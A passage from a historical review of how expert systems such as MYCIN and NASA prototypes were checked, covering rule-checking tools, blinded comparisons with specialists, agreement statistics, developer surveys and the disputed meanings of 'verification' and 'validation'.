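COVER also seems to have missed gaps in the NASA program's rules. Preece gives no figure for gaps, although Rushby and Crow's tests showed that the program had no rules for several simultaneous commands. This may be because the program treated a side of the backpack as working whenever none of its failure rules applied. A missing rule therefore had the same effect as a healthy backpack, and a tool would need to know which cases could be left without a rule. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes a trial of another tool, Lockheed's EVA, on the same program, so at least three sets of checks were tried on this one small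 prototype.

### Inspectors with and without a tool

A person has to read a tool's report and decide which of the anomalies are faults. Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, at the American contractor SAIC, tested how much tools helped people to do this. Their report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, describes a three-day experiment. Its 20 participants came from three nuclear utilities, the regulator's training centre, the University of Maryland and two companies, one of them SAIC.

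Ten participants examined a program that tracked emergency procedures at a boiling-water reactor, and the other ten examined one that assessed the safety of a pressurised-water reactor. In each group, five used only manual methods, such as reading the rules or tracing each requirement to the rules that dealt with it. The other five also had the results of automated tools. The groups had similar experience of nuclear engineering and software.

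Preece reports that the researchers had seeded faults in both programs. Participants with a tool found almost twice as many faults as those without, in 18% less time, and made half as many false reports. Groups that used VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found 59% of the seeded faults, and groups that used a tool called MetaCheck found 69%.

MetaCheck did not exist as a working tool, so the researchers simulated its results using additional engineering information about the two programs. The 69% is therefore an estimate of what people might achieve if somebody could build such a tool, but it suggests that a checker would be more useful if it had information about the reactor as well as the logic of the rules.

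This was the only one of the five studies with a control group of people, and it is good evidence that tools help inspectors. But each group had only five people, so one exceptionally good or bad inspector could noticeably change the results. The experiment also included no testing, so it doesn't show whether the participants would have found more faults by spending the three days running the programs on sample emergencies.

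### Three tools on one rule base

Preece, Talbot and Vignollet's experiment at the University of Savoie in France, published in 1997, supplied some of the information about overlap that was missing from the Minnesota study. They used a real 207-rule program for diagnosing aerospace faults, and made three altered versions of it, each with its own independently created set of seeded faults. They then ran three tools on every version:

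- SACCO, a static checker for redundancy and conflict, found at least 35% of the faults in each version.
- COCTO, a static checker for gaps, found at least 27%.
- SYCOJET, which generates test cases to exercise a chosen share of the rules, led to the discovery of at least 27%.

Together, the three tools found at least 61% of the faults in each version. Fewer than 29% of the faults they detected were found by more than one tool, so a developer who dropped any one of the three could have missed many faults.

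Preece argues that this is the best evidence of the five for using several methods together, but that three altered versions are too few for statistical confidence. All three were versions of the same program, so the result might differ for a rule base with another structure. The researchers limited SYCOJET's tests to at most 46% of the rules to save computing time, so its figure is not a fair measure of testing in general.

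The researchers were not entirely independent either. Vignollet had co-written a paper presenting SACCO and SYCOJET, and Preece had written the first version of COVER before taking part in the Concordia study. At Savoie, however, using independently created faults reduced the risk that someone would choose faults to suit the tools.

### Why the percentages cannot be combined

Three of the five studies give detection rates for static checking: between 19% and 38% in Minnesota, 59% for the inspectors who used VERITE, and at least 35% for SACCO. Preece considers it almost impossible to combine the studies into a single detection rate.

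The programs were too different for their scores to be compared directly. Testers could try every input of the Minnesota program, but doing so with the Savoie program would have taken too much computing. The checkers also had different abilities. If one compares pairs of rules and another follows chains of rules, their average score does not describe either. Although the seeded faults in the Minnesota, SAIC and Savoie experiments were similar, Preece found subtle differences that make comparison hard. A different mix of faults can change the score even if the tool stays the same, as with the ten faults in the lorry program.

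The studies did not measure the same thing either. The 59% is for people using a tool, who may have found some of those faults by reading the rules. SACCO's 35% is its lowest score across three versions, and the Minnesota figures are for faults from separate phases of development. The SRI and Concordia studies have no detection rates to average.

Preece concludes only that some evidence suggests different methods find different faults, and that no method has proved so weak that developers should abandon it.

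### What a static check leaves behind

In an earlier survey, Preece used "verification" for tests with a yes-or-no result, such as whether a rule base is consistent. If the Minnesota program's developers had corrected every fault that the static checker found, without introducing new ones, the rule base would have passed the check and they could have called it verified in this sense. It would still have contained 62% of the seeded specification faults, 73% of the design faults and 81% of the implementation faults.

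Better tools miss fewer faults, but still a considerable number. SACCO missed up to 65% of the faults in a version of the Savoie program, and inspectors using VERITE missed 41% in the nuclear programs. The 61% from Savoie includes faults that SYCOJET found by testing, so it is not a result for static checks alone. Preece gives no figure for SACCO and COCTO together.

A buyer cannot use any of these percentages to work out how many faults remain in another rule base. If a developer has verified a system only by static checks, the buyer can conclude that the checker no longer reports the patterns it looks for. To judge how useful that is, the buyer would need to know which patterns those were, whether the checker followed chains of rules, and how else the developer looked for faults.

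### The missing data on proof and a larger experiment

Preece found no data on the effectiveness of formal proof or cross-reference verification for expert systems. In cross-reference verification, engineers compare descriptions of the same system, such as its design and the finished program. All five studies applied their methods only to finished programs, nearly all of which consisted of rules, so they don't show how many faults developers could have found by checking a design before turning it into rules.

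Rushby and Crow did attempt this more demanding kind of verification, trying to show that the backpack program carried out its steps in the correct sequence. They had written a simplified mathematical account of the rule language, which deliberately left out how the engine chooses between several applicable rules. They could not reconcile the program's behaviour with that account, and while trying to find out why, they discovered the problem with the order of the rules. The failed verification therefore exposed a fault that the tests did not, although a single case is not enough to calculate a detection rate.

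Preece proposed a much larger experiment to fill these gaps:

1. List the types of expert system that need checking, and build examples of each as a conceptual model, a design and a finished program, using different development methods.
2. Define a standard version of each checking method, so that everyone who tests it is testing the same thing.
3. Describe realistic faults on the basis of errors in actual projects.
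4. Insert these faults into the examples, preferably automatically, and apply each suitable method to enough altered versions to give statistically significant results.

This would take a great deal of work. Even five types of system, with three descriptions of each, 30 altered versions of every description and four methods, would require 5 × 3 × 30 × 4 = 1,800 trials. The list of systems would also go out of date as developers invented new types. Realistic faults would be hard to collect, partly because, as Preece notes, developers do not want to advertise their failures.

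Preece adds that conventional software engineers knew little more about how their own methods compared in effectiveness, but that people had still built many reliable programs of both kinds. Preece repeated the proposal and the assessment in a later version of the paper, still relying on the same five studies.

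## Comparisons with human experts and surveys of developers

Static checks could not distinguish a safe chemotherapy adviser from one that gave the opposite doses, so developers also asked experts to judge a program's advice. Meseguer and Preece (1995) explain in *Verification and validation of knowledge-based systems with formal specifications* that developers often had no other standard. Users, experts and programmers seldom shared a full understanding of what an expert system was supposed to do, so they rarely wrote a specification. Most early validation therefore compared the program directly with people.

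In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built a program called MYCIN to advise doctors on treating serious infections. Their third evaluation of its advice was one of the most careful comparisons with human experts.

### The first two MYCIN studies

*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, describes two earlier attempts to evaluate the system. In the first, five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved just under 75% of it. In the second, the developers recruited ten specialists, half of them from other centres, and gave them the patients' charts. Some took more than a year to return the forms. The approval rate was again about 75%, although the developers had considerably improved the rules since the first attempt.

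This disappointed the developers, who wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before any doctor used the program. But they didn't know what score a human specialist would get. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer, which may have made them stricter. One objected that the program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

### The blinded study

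Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems by mixing the program's advice with advice from people. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten patients with infectious meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The cases all had to be difficult to diagnose and had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers summarised what was known about each patient before treatment and gave MYCIN only these summaries.

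Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident doctor and a medical student received the same summaries. None of them had worked on MYCIN, and they could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. Their eight prescriptions for each patient, together with MYCIN's advice and the treatment the hospital had given, made ten.

The judges were eight specialists from outside Stanford who had published on the treatment of meningitis. For each patient they wrote down their own choice of treatment, then classed each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and in a standard format, and the judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, one from each judge for each patient:

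| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Patients for whom at least five judges accepted the treatment | Patients whose treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
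| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, and Yu and colleagues reasonably concluded that it compared favourably with the Stanford specialists. But it beat the best of them, Specialist 1, by only two ratings out of 80, which is too small a margin to show that it was better. Their statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but this was to be expected because one of them was a student.

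Yu and colleagues considered the small number of patients the study's main limitation. They had also deliberately chosen difficult cases, so the percentages don't show how often experts would accept MYCIN's advice on ordinary ones. The study covered only the choice of drugs before the laboratory had identified the cause of the infection. It didn't show whether doctors would use the program or whether their patients would benefit.

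### What counted as correct

Yu and colleagues checked whether each treatment would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually identified, and they also asked the judges to assess it. The results could differ, because a doctor who gave every patient several powerful drugs could do well on the first standard and still be prescribing badly. The county hospital's doctors never missed a treatable cause, but they gave eight of the ten patients two or three drugs, and six of those eight needed only one drug or none.

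By contrast, in three cases a majority of the judges did not rate MYCIN's treatment as acceptable, although it covered the organism in all three. In one of these cases, MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, as did four of the eight judges. The other four prescribed penicillin with a second drug and rated penicillin alone as not acceptable, so the case counted against MYCIN.

MYCIN's developers still preferred to judge the program by expert opinion rather than by the patient's eventual outcome. *The Problem of Evaluation* argues that it would be odd to call the program wrong for missing a rare organism that no expert would have expected. Patients can also die after the best available treatment or recover after a poor one. The developers therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both proved wrong.

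This standard is clear only when the experts agree, and they often did not. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, compared every pair of judges and found that on average two judges agreed about whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight judges agreed. Of the 800 ratings in the table, 428 (53.5%) were "acceptable". Two judges who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about 0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 50% of the time, so the real judges agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

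Letsinger looked for a simple cause of the disagreement, but it wasn't concentrated on a few patients or prescribers, and it didn't arise because some judges were stricter than others. Signs of different schools of thought were too slight to explain much. The judges also contradicted themselves in 37 of the 800 ratings, for instance by rating identical treatments differently, possibly because they reacted to the doses, which the researchers had asked them to ignore.

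Such disagreement limits the score that even an excellent program can get. Letsinger treated the judges' own choices as additional prescriptions and found that the other judges accepted them about 70% of the time on average, so the original target of 90% was probably unrealistic. Even 70% may be too high, because the judges could look at the ten prescriptions before choosing their own. *The Problem of Evaluation* puts the best ratings of the Stanford faculty at 70–80%, but the published results are lower. No faculty member got more than 62.5% of the ratings or convinced a majority in more than five of the ten cases.

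Disagreement also makes it harder to tell good programs from bad ones. If the judges had split evenly over every prescription, MYCIN and the student would both have scored about 40 out of 80. The freight company's tester had only one experienced loader accept 500 plans, so the test could not show whether loaders disagreed.

The experts can also be wrong. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a program for selecting staff. During validation, one of its developers discovered that the previous expert had missed or misinterpreted something in several test cases. The program had decided these cases correctly, but a simple count of agreements would have recorded them as its errors.

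### Statistical tests of agreement

Balci and Smith (1986), in *Validation of Expert System Performance*, complained that most validation of expert systems had been informal and in some cases "of dubious value". The following year, they and Robert O'Keefe proposed treating validation as a statistical test. The hypothesis, as O'Keefe and O'Leary state it, is that the system is valid for an acceptable range of performance over a prescribed set of inputs. Developers must therefore decide in advance how well the program needs to perform and what kinds of cases it will handle.

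If the program and the expert both produce numbers, or a judge gives each a mark, the developers subtract the expert's result from the program's in each of n cases. Let d be the average difference and s the standard deviation of the differences. The 95% confidence interval is d ± t·s/√n, where t comes from a standard table and is about 2 unless the sample is very small. If the interval includes zero, the difference between the program and the expert is not statistically significant.

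Suppose a judge marks loading plans out of ten. The lorry program scores half a mark less than an experienced loader on average, with a standard deviation of 2. With 16 loads, the interval is −1.57 to 0.57, which includes zero, so the program passes. With 100 loads, the interval is −0.90 to −0.10, so the same program fails. A developer who tests less is therefore more likely to get a favourable result.

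O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that small samples need careful interpretation. They also report Hilden and Habbema's (1990) objection that developers should have to prove that a system is good instead of assuming it is until somebody proves otherwise. A developer could do this by requiring the whole interval to lie above −1, so that the program is very unlikely to be more than one mark worse than the loader. Under that rule, the program fails with 16 loads and passes with 100.

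Parts of an answer may also depend on each other. O'Keefe, Balci and Smith pointed out that two drugs may each be a valid prescription while the combination is unacceptable. Testing the program's choices one drug at a time would miss this, so the developers need a method for judging the drugs together.

When the answers are categories, such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable", O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If p is the observed rate of agreement and q is the rate expected by chance, then

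κ = (p − q) / (1 − q).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. O'Keefe and O'Leary note that 95–98% of American firms do not go bankrupt in a given year. A program that always answered "not bankrupt" would therefore classify at least 95% of firms correctly, but its kappa would be 0.

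In one worked example, an expert and a program sort 20 cases into three categories and agree on 65% of them. The agreement expected by chance is 48.75%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.32. With only 20 cases, this is not significantly better than chance. For the MYCIN judges, 59% agreement against about 50% expected by chance gives a kappa of only about 0.18.

When there are several experts, O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest measuring how well the experts agree with one another before testing the program. If they agree well, the developers can compare the program with the group. Otherwise, the developers must decide what to count as valid, because the kappa statistic measures how much the experts disagree but cannot show which of them is right.

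### Weighting the experts by competence

Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, later tried to settle such disagreements by giving more weight to the experts who seemed most competent on each case. They compare their method to the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal of 1950 in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. In their version, nobody has to guess which answer is the machine's. The method has five steps:

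1. Generate a very large set of test cases from the way the program's outputs depend on its inputs, then reduce it to a manageable number.
2. Have the experts and the program solve each case, remove the names from the solutions, mix them up and have the experts rate them all.
3. Combine the ratings into a score for the program on each case.
4. Average these scores for the whole program, for each of its possible answers and for each rule.
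5. Replace rules that led to worse solutions than the best available, and start again.

The MYCIN study used separate prescribers and judges, but here the same experts do both jobs, which provides evidence of their competence. An expert is given less weight on a case if they answer "I don't know", give their own anonymous solution low marks after seeing the others, rate with little certainty, or produce a solution that colleagues rate poorly.

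For each expert i, let aᵢ be the estimated competence on the case, cᵢ the expert's stated certainty and rᵢ the rating of the program's solution, all between 0 and 1. The program's score on the case is the weighted average

v = (a₁c₁r₁ + … + aₙcₙrₙ) / (a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ).

Suppose three loaders rate a plan. The first has a competence of 0.9, is completely certain and rates the plan 1. The second has a competence of 0.6 and a certainty of 0.5, and rates it 0. The third has a competence of 0.3, is completely certain and also rates it 0. The weights are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so the score is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. A simple average would be 0.33.

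The score depends heavily on the estimates of competence, which depend partly on what the other experts think. If only one loader notices that a plan is dangerous, that loader's ratings might count for less because the others dislike the loader's alternative. Knauf and colleagues assume that the experts collectively know everything relevant, even if no individual does. The fifth step of the procedure changes the rules to produce the solutions that the experts rated highest, so any mistake the experts share could become part of the program. The paper explains the procedure but reports no trial of it.

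### The IBM and NASA survey

Few developers did anything as thorough as the MYCIN study. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine stages in the life of an expert system, from first design to general release. It says that many systems never got past the third, in which developers try out informal test cases and ask experts for comments. It names only MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, another expert system, as the main examples of structured performance evaluation.

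Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert give a broader picture of ordinary practice in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*. Kelley and Hamilton worked for IBM and Culbert for NASA, which expected to use many expert systems on its planned space station. The three sent questionnaires to people from about sixty projects and then interviewed some of them. They asked how accurate each system was, how its developers had decided what it should do, how they had checked it and what difficulties they had met.

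Seventy people replied, 93% of them developers. About 70% of the systems were in operation and the rest were prototypes, although some of the "prototypes" had users. Three quarters of the systems diagnosed faults or other problems, and 73% were in aerospace. The systems took an average of 23 person-months to build, and most were not part of a larger software system. The results may therefore be a poor guide to, say, a bank's loan adviser or software built into a spacecraft's controls.

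Of the systems, 52% had no documented requirements. The interviews suggest that developers had sometimes thought about requirements without documenting them. Some associated the word "requirements" with a formal document that someone had to approve before work could begin, and thought this too formal for expert systems. Others built a prototype first, then wrote down the requirements and tested the system against them. In 75% of cases, consulting an expert had helped to determine what the system should do.

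The respondents reported these methods of checking:

- 66% used function-based testing;
- 59% had an expert in the subject check the rules or other recorded knowledge;
- 44% used structure-based testing.

Many projects combined methods, but each method was used alone in at least one project. On average, respondents estimated that verification and validation took 24% of development effort.

The 44% figure for structure-based testing surprised Kelley and colleagues, because researchers thought this kind of testing was hard to apply to expert systems. They learned in the interviews that the testing was much less thorough than the figure suggested. Many developers had written tests meant to cover all the important rules but had never measured how many rules the tests used. Developers also generally tested each rule as if it were independent of the others, which could miss contradictions that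 depend on a chain of rules, such as the one between a reduced dose and no treatment.

The difficulties respondents named most often were determining how much of the system their tests covered (63%) and checking that the knowledge was right (60%). Fewer mentioned the complexity of the problem (40%) or the analysis of real-time performance (33%). The last figure is doubtful because the researchers meant predicting how long a system would take to respond, while many respondents thought they meant making it run fast enough.

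Among developers, 33% called the work easy, 34% moderately difficult, 27% hard and 5% impossible. All the users called it hard, but there were only about five of them.

Respondents' views of the results are also difficult to reconcile. Although 79% had expected the system to be at least as accurate as the expert, 62% estimated that it was less accurate. Yet 96% of those who gave an opinion thought their system at least as reliable as ordinary software. Respondents may have understood "accurate" and "reliable" differently. The figures are also estimates, mostly from people who had built the systems themselves, and the few users who responded tended to give lower estimates of accuracy.

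### What the survey meant for the space station

Kelley and colleagues then compared this practice with NASA's existing rules for checking software on the space station. Removing duplicates left 50 technical requirements. They judged that 27 were general enough to apply to any software and that developers could meet another seven with existing methods. The remaining 16 were unusually difficult or impossible for expert systems to meet.

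Five of the 16 assumed that developers had a detailed list of requirements, which they usually did not. Four assumed that developers would finish each stage before starting the next, but many repeatedly revised a prototype instead. The other seven each had a different problem. For example, developers relied so heavily on the expert that independent verification, which meant checking the system without that person or with a different one, might not be feasible.

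Kelley and colleagues recommended developing requirements for checking expert systems, working on the difficulties that respondents mentioned most often, and choosing a suitable development process. They also called for criteria for classifying systems by intended use and for a study of which analysis tools could help. They advised NASA to adapt its existing standards instead of writing separate ones, since most already applied and it is often unclear where an expert system ends and conventional software begins.

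### O'Leary's survey and what developers had actually checked

A 1991 survey of expert-system developers by Daniel O'Leary also found that testing was common. O'Keefe and O'Leary report that running test cases appeared to be the dominant method of systematic validation. Developers either gave the program cases that an expert had already solved or gave new cases to both the program and an expert, then compared the answers. Validation generally received a significantly smaller share of the budget than planned, because developers tended to think further development was more important. These findings are again self-reported, and the two surveys had different respondents and questions, so their results cannot be combined.

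Both surveys suggest that in practice a "verified" expert system was usually one that had given the expected answers in a selection of cases. Without written requirements, developers could not have verified a system in Boehm's sense, because they had no specification to check it against. If they wrote the requirements after building the prototype, passing a test against them might show only that the system still behaved as it had when they described it.

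The expert who supplied the expected answers was often not independent either. Meseguer and Preece say that the person who inspected the rules during development had usually provided the knowledge in them, and that independent experts were seldom available. An expert who wrongly believes that a crate becomes heavy at 300 kg, not 200, will put 300 into the rule and then approve the resulting plans. Some developers asked the expert to sign a statement that the system performed at the expert's own level. O'Keefe and O'Leary thought this was convenient for legal liability but doubted that it validated the system.

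## How expert-system researchers disagreed over the word

Researchers recommended searching an expert system's rules for contradictions, comparing the finished program with any written requirements, and asking experts to judge its advice. They disagreed about which of these checks to call verification.

The researchers who argued about the word met regularly. From 1988 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a yearly workshop on verifying, validating and testing expert systems. O'Leary (1994) reports in *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems* that the first five workshops produced about 125 papers. The international and European AI conferences held similar workshops, and European researchers started their own series, EUROVAV. Large projects received money from ESPRIT, a European research programme for information technology, from the American defence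 research agency DARPA, and from NASA. But the meetings could be small, and Preece counted only fifteen people at the European workshop of 1994. The AAAI proceedings mostly reached only attendees. Lydiard complained in 1992 that the other papers were scattered over so many conferences and journals that researchers could not easily keep up or standardise their terms.

### Definitions from 1982 to 2001

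Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, who wrote the ONCOCIN rule checker, used "verification" broadly, to cover tests as well as static checks. In the book chapter based on their 1982 article, they divide "verifying that a system is accurate and reliable" into two parts. The first is to check that the knowledge base is correct, which their checker helped with. The second is to verify that the program interprets and applies this knowledge correctly. For this they refer readers to the part of the book on evaluation, which covers the comparisons between MYCIN and human specialists. They also describe a "verification mechanism" in EMYCIN, a shell built from MYCIN, which tested the system by running a case and comparing the conclusions with stored answers that somebody had reviewed and corrected.

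Ten years later, Lydiard applied verification to the development process and validation to its product. At the end of each phase, engineers verify that their work is consistent with itself and with whatever they derived it from. Validation should show, among other things, that the final results conform to the stated requirements, which Boehm's scheme counts as verification. Lydiard nevertheless introduced the two definitions with versions of Boehm's two questions and presented the definitions as the most commonly accepted ones.

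Lydiard doesn't follow these definitions consistently. Lydiard treats checking that the knowledge base agrees with current expertise as part of validation. But later in the article, Lydiard describes checking whether an expert's knowledge is correct, for instance by consulting several other experts, as one approach to verification.

For O'Keefe and O'Leary, verification means eliminating errors and making sure that the system matches its specification, while validation is more concerned with the quality of its decisions. Their idea of verification includes checks that use knowledge of the subject as well as checks on the logical form of the rules. In their example, a description of a living room is probably incomplete if it includes no couch, and probably incorrect if it includes a bathtub. A tool that had this information could report both problems.

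Preece's definition of verification changed several times. In a survey of North American work, written in about 1994, Preece defines verification as tests with a yes-or-no result and evaluation as tests whose results need interpretation, with validation covering both. The next year, in the report on the European workshop, Preece defines verification as determining whether developers have built a system to comply with "certain formally-specified properties", such as consistency. Plant and Preece (1996) repeat this almost word for word in *special issue on verification and validation*. But in another 1995 article, Meseguer and Preece define verification as demonstrating whether a system meets its specified requirements, and in 2001 Preece again refers to the users' specified requirements. These differences don't necessarily show confusion, since Meseguer and Preece offer their definitions only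 for their article, which is about formal specifications.

Gonzalez and Barr (2000), in *Validation And Verification Of Intelligent Systems*, complained of "great confusion" about what "verification" and "validation" meant and how they differed. Barr and Klavans (2001) restated Gonzalez and Barr's definitions in *Verification and Validation of Language Processing Systems*. Verification means ensuring that the system conforms to its specifications and that its knowledge base is consistent and complete within itself. Validation means ensuring that the system's output is equivalent to that of human experts given the same inputs.

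The table applies each definition to three checks. A dash means that the definition does not deal with the check separately.

| Source | Searching the rules for contradictions | Comparing the finished program with written requirements | Comparing its advice with experts' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suwa and colleagues, 1982–84 | verification | – | verification |
| Lydiard, 1992 | verification | validation | validation |
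| O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993 | verification | verification | validation |
| Preece, about 1994 | verification | verification if the result is yes or no, otherwise evaluation | evaluation |
| Preece, 1995; Plant and Preece, 1996 | verification | verification if the requirement is a formally specified property, otherwise validation | validation |
| Meseguer and Preece, 1995 | verification | verification if the requirements are formal, validation if they are informal | validation |
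| Gonzalez and Barr, 2000 | verification | verification | validation |
| Preece, 2001 | verification | verification | validation |

All the definitions of verification include the search for contradictions, and most exclude the comparison with experts. They differ most on whether to include the comparison with written requirements.

### How the same check changes its name

One of the lorry program's requirements was that the loads on the two sides differ by no more than 300 kg when the lorry leaves the depot. Suppose a tester runs the finished program on 100 loads and measures the difference each time. O'Keefe and O'Leary would call this test verification, because it compares the program with its specification. Lydiard would call it validation, because it compares the final product with a stated requirement.

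Under the definition that Preece used in early 1995, whether a test counts as verification or validation depends on how the requirement is written. If it is written as |L − R| ≤ 300, it is a formally specified property, and the tester is verifying the program. If the same requirement is written in English, the tester is validating the program, even though the measurements and results are identical. Meseguer and Preece make a similar distinction. Without a formal specification, they write, developers can verify that a program is internally consistent, but can only validate it for approximate compliance with the informal requirements. Their reason is practical, since informal requirements may be ambiguous or incomplete, and nobody can be sure of having tested them fully.

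The yes-or-no definition has a similar difficulty. Suppose an experienced loader accepts 460 of the program's 500 plans. Whether this is good enough is a matter of interpretation, so in the terms Preece used around 1994, the exercise is an evaluation. But if the freight company had set a pass mark of 450 beforehand, the result would be a plain yes, and the same exercise would seem to count as verification.

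Even static checks had other names outside these definitions. Lydiard describes VIVA, an ESPRIT project whose planned tools included static checks as "off-line validation" and testing as "on-line validation". The project was to build on tools including SACCO, the static checker from the Savoie experiment. Lydiard also describes validation as the purpose of the Knowledge Integrity Checker at Britain's Turing Institute, which looked for subsumed and circular rules much as CHECK did. Many development packages came with simpler checks of a program's structure, but developers mostly saw these as debugging aids and made little or no use of them for verification. Suwa and colleagues had also called their checking "knowledge base debugging".

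"Evaluation" was no clearer. O'Keefe and O'Leary put it at the top of a five-level scheme, in which each level depends on the one below:

1. verification;
2. validation;
3. credibility, or how far users believe the system;
4. assessment, which covers matters such as its speed and how it communicates with users;
5. evaluation, or what the system is worth to its users and the organisation.

Some expert-system researchers complained that people often misused "evaluation" to mean validation. In about 1994, Preece treated evaluation as one of the two kinds of validation. Lydiard considered it a feature of both verification and validation.

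Researchers also differed over whether validation includes verification. Plant and Preece treat verification as part of validation, so a developer who claims to have validated a program should also have checked it for contradictions. O'Keefe and O'Leary treat the two as separate levels, although they would expect a program that fails verification to have trouble with validation too.

### Can anyone verify a program without a specification?

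The expert-system researchers had a substantive reason to disagree over the word "verification." If it means checking a program against its specification, it is unclear why searching for contradictions should count when nobody has written a specification.

Meseguer and Preece answer that, strictly speaking, neither verification nor validation is possible without a specification, but that the specification can be implicit. A tool that looks for contradictions relies on the requirement that the rule base be free of them, which applies to programs on any subject. On this view, the ONCOCIN checker did compare the rules with a specification, although nobody at the clinic had to write it down.

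This makes the static checks fit the definition, but it also makes the definition very broad. Meseguer and Preece explain the early comparisons with human experts the same way, as based on an implicit requirement that the program emulate those experts. If an implicit requirement is enough for verification, the MYCIN study was verification too. Meseguer and Preece still call such comparisons validation, but the idea of an implicit specification doesn't explain why. To separate verification from validation, they would have to say which implicit requirements count as specified.

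They also mention a simpler explanation, that people called the tools "verifiers" because the tests were logical in nature. Mathematicians and logicians use "verify" for working through a proof or a calculation, which they can do without a list of customer requirements.

Since a consistent rule base can still produce bad advice, Meseguer and Preece wanted developers to check requirements specific to the subject as well. For example, a program for diagnosing infections must not ignore a bacterium that could kill the patient, even if it is unlikely to be the cause. No tool can check this requirement until somebody has written it down precisely. Meseguer and Preece thought formal specifications would help, but knew of nobody who had used them in practice for this purpose with expert systems.

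### O'Leary's claim of a consensus

O'Leary was more optimistic about the terminology. He acknowledged controversy over how to define the terms, but saw a general consensus that validation means building the right system and verification means building the system right.

This fairly describes what people wrote. O'Leary attributes the formula to the 1987 article by O'Keefe, Balci and Smith, and had used it in his survey with O'Keefe. Outside that group, Meseguer and Preece also adopt it, Preece returns to it in 2001, and Lydiard poses it as questions in almost the same words.

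The table shows that this agreement did not extend to particular checks. Lydiard and Preece start from nearly identical phrases, but one calls comparing a system with its written requirements validation, and the other calls it verification. Both uses are possible because "built right" has several senses. It can mean that the system's rules don't contradict each other, that the system matches its specification, or that its developers checked each stage of their work against the one before. A system can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

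Lydiard, by contrast, surveyed the literature and the papers from the 1991 EUROVAV meeting and concluded that authors often used "verification" and "validation" interchangeably and kept redefining them. O'Leary and Lydiard could both be right if researchers repeated the formula in their introductions and then ignored it. Lydiard did find that most authors agreed any new definitions for expert systems should be compatible with those of software engineering, but software engineers had not settled on one definition either.

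### Proposals for common terms

Thomas Hoppe and Pedro Meseguer tried to resolve this. Lydiard had already cited their 1991 paper on the problem, and they later published a full proposal in *VVT terminology* (Hoppe and Meseguer, 1993). They wanted to reach a broad consensus among researchers and to make the field easier for outsiders to understand. They defined a small number of general terms and used these to classify particular problems by their features. They also listed the meanings of verification, validation, testing and evaluation, and discussed how these related to the established terms of software engineering. They offered their terminology only as a proposal because they thought that terminology has to evolve and that nobody can prescribe it.

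At the European AI conference in 1992, Jean-Pierre Laurent presented competing proposals for how to define the term, and Preece's yes-or-no definition of about 1994 follows them.

Neither proposal seems to have become standard. Preece had moved to a different definition by 1995. When Meseguer and Preece defined the terms that year, they took the formula from the 1987 article and did not cite the proposal Meseguer had published two years earlier. They did cite Laurent's, but for a point about specifications. In 1996 Plant and Preece prefaced their definitions with "roughly speaking", and in 2000 Gonzalez and Barr still found several competing interpretations. These are only a few papers, and other researchers may have adopted one of the proposals. But if Hoppe and Meseguer's terms had become the common vocabulary, Meseguer would probably have used them in 1995.

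Gonzalez and Barr's definition of verification usefully includes both searching for contradictions and comparing the program with a specification, but it leaves open what to call a program that has passed only one of these checks. Their definition of validation is more questionable because it makes agreement with human experts the standard, even where the experts are wrong. Meseguer and Preece thought the least desirable situation for a developer was to have no requirement except to emulate people.

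A more practical solution was to name the technique and what it was applied to. O'Leary proposed that each method of checking belongs to a particular "artifact" that developers produce, or to a group of artifacts. In 2001, Preece similarly listed inspection, static verification, formal proof, cross-reference verification and testing, and showed which can apply to a conceptual model, a design or a finished program. A reader who sees that a developer carried out "static verification of the design" can tell what the developer did, even if the reader defines verification differently.

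### Language processing

In 2001 Valerie Barr and Judith Klavans applied the definitions from the previous year to programs that process human language, such as machine translators. They noted that the whole area had suffered from too many definitions, and cited Barr's paper "A quagmire of terminology", given the same year at FLAIRS, a Florida AI conference. Language researchers added to the difficulty because they already had their own word, "evaluation", and several ways of classifying it.

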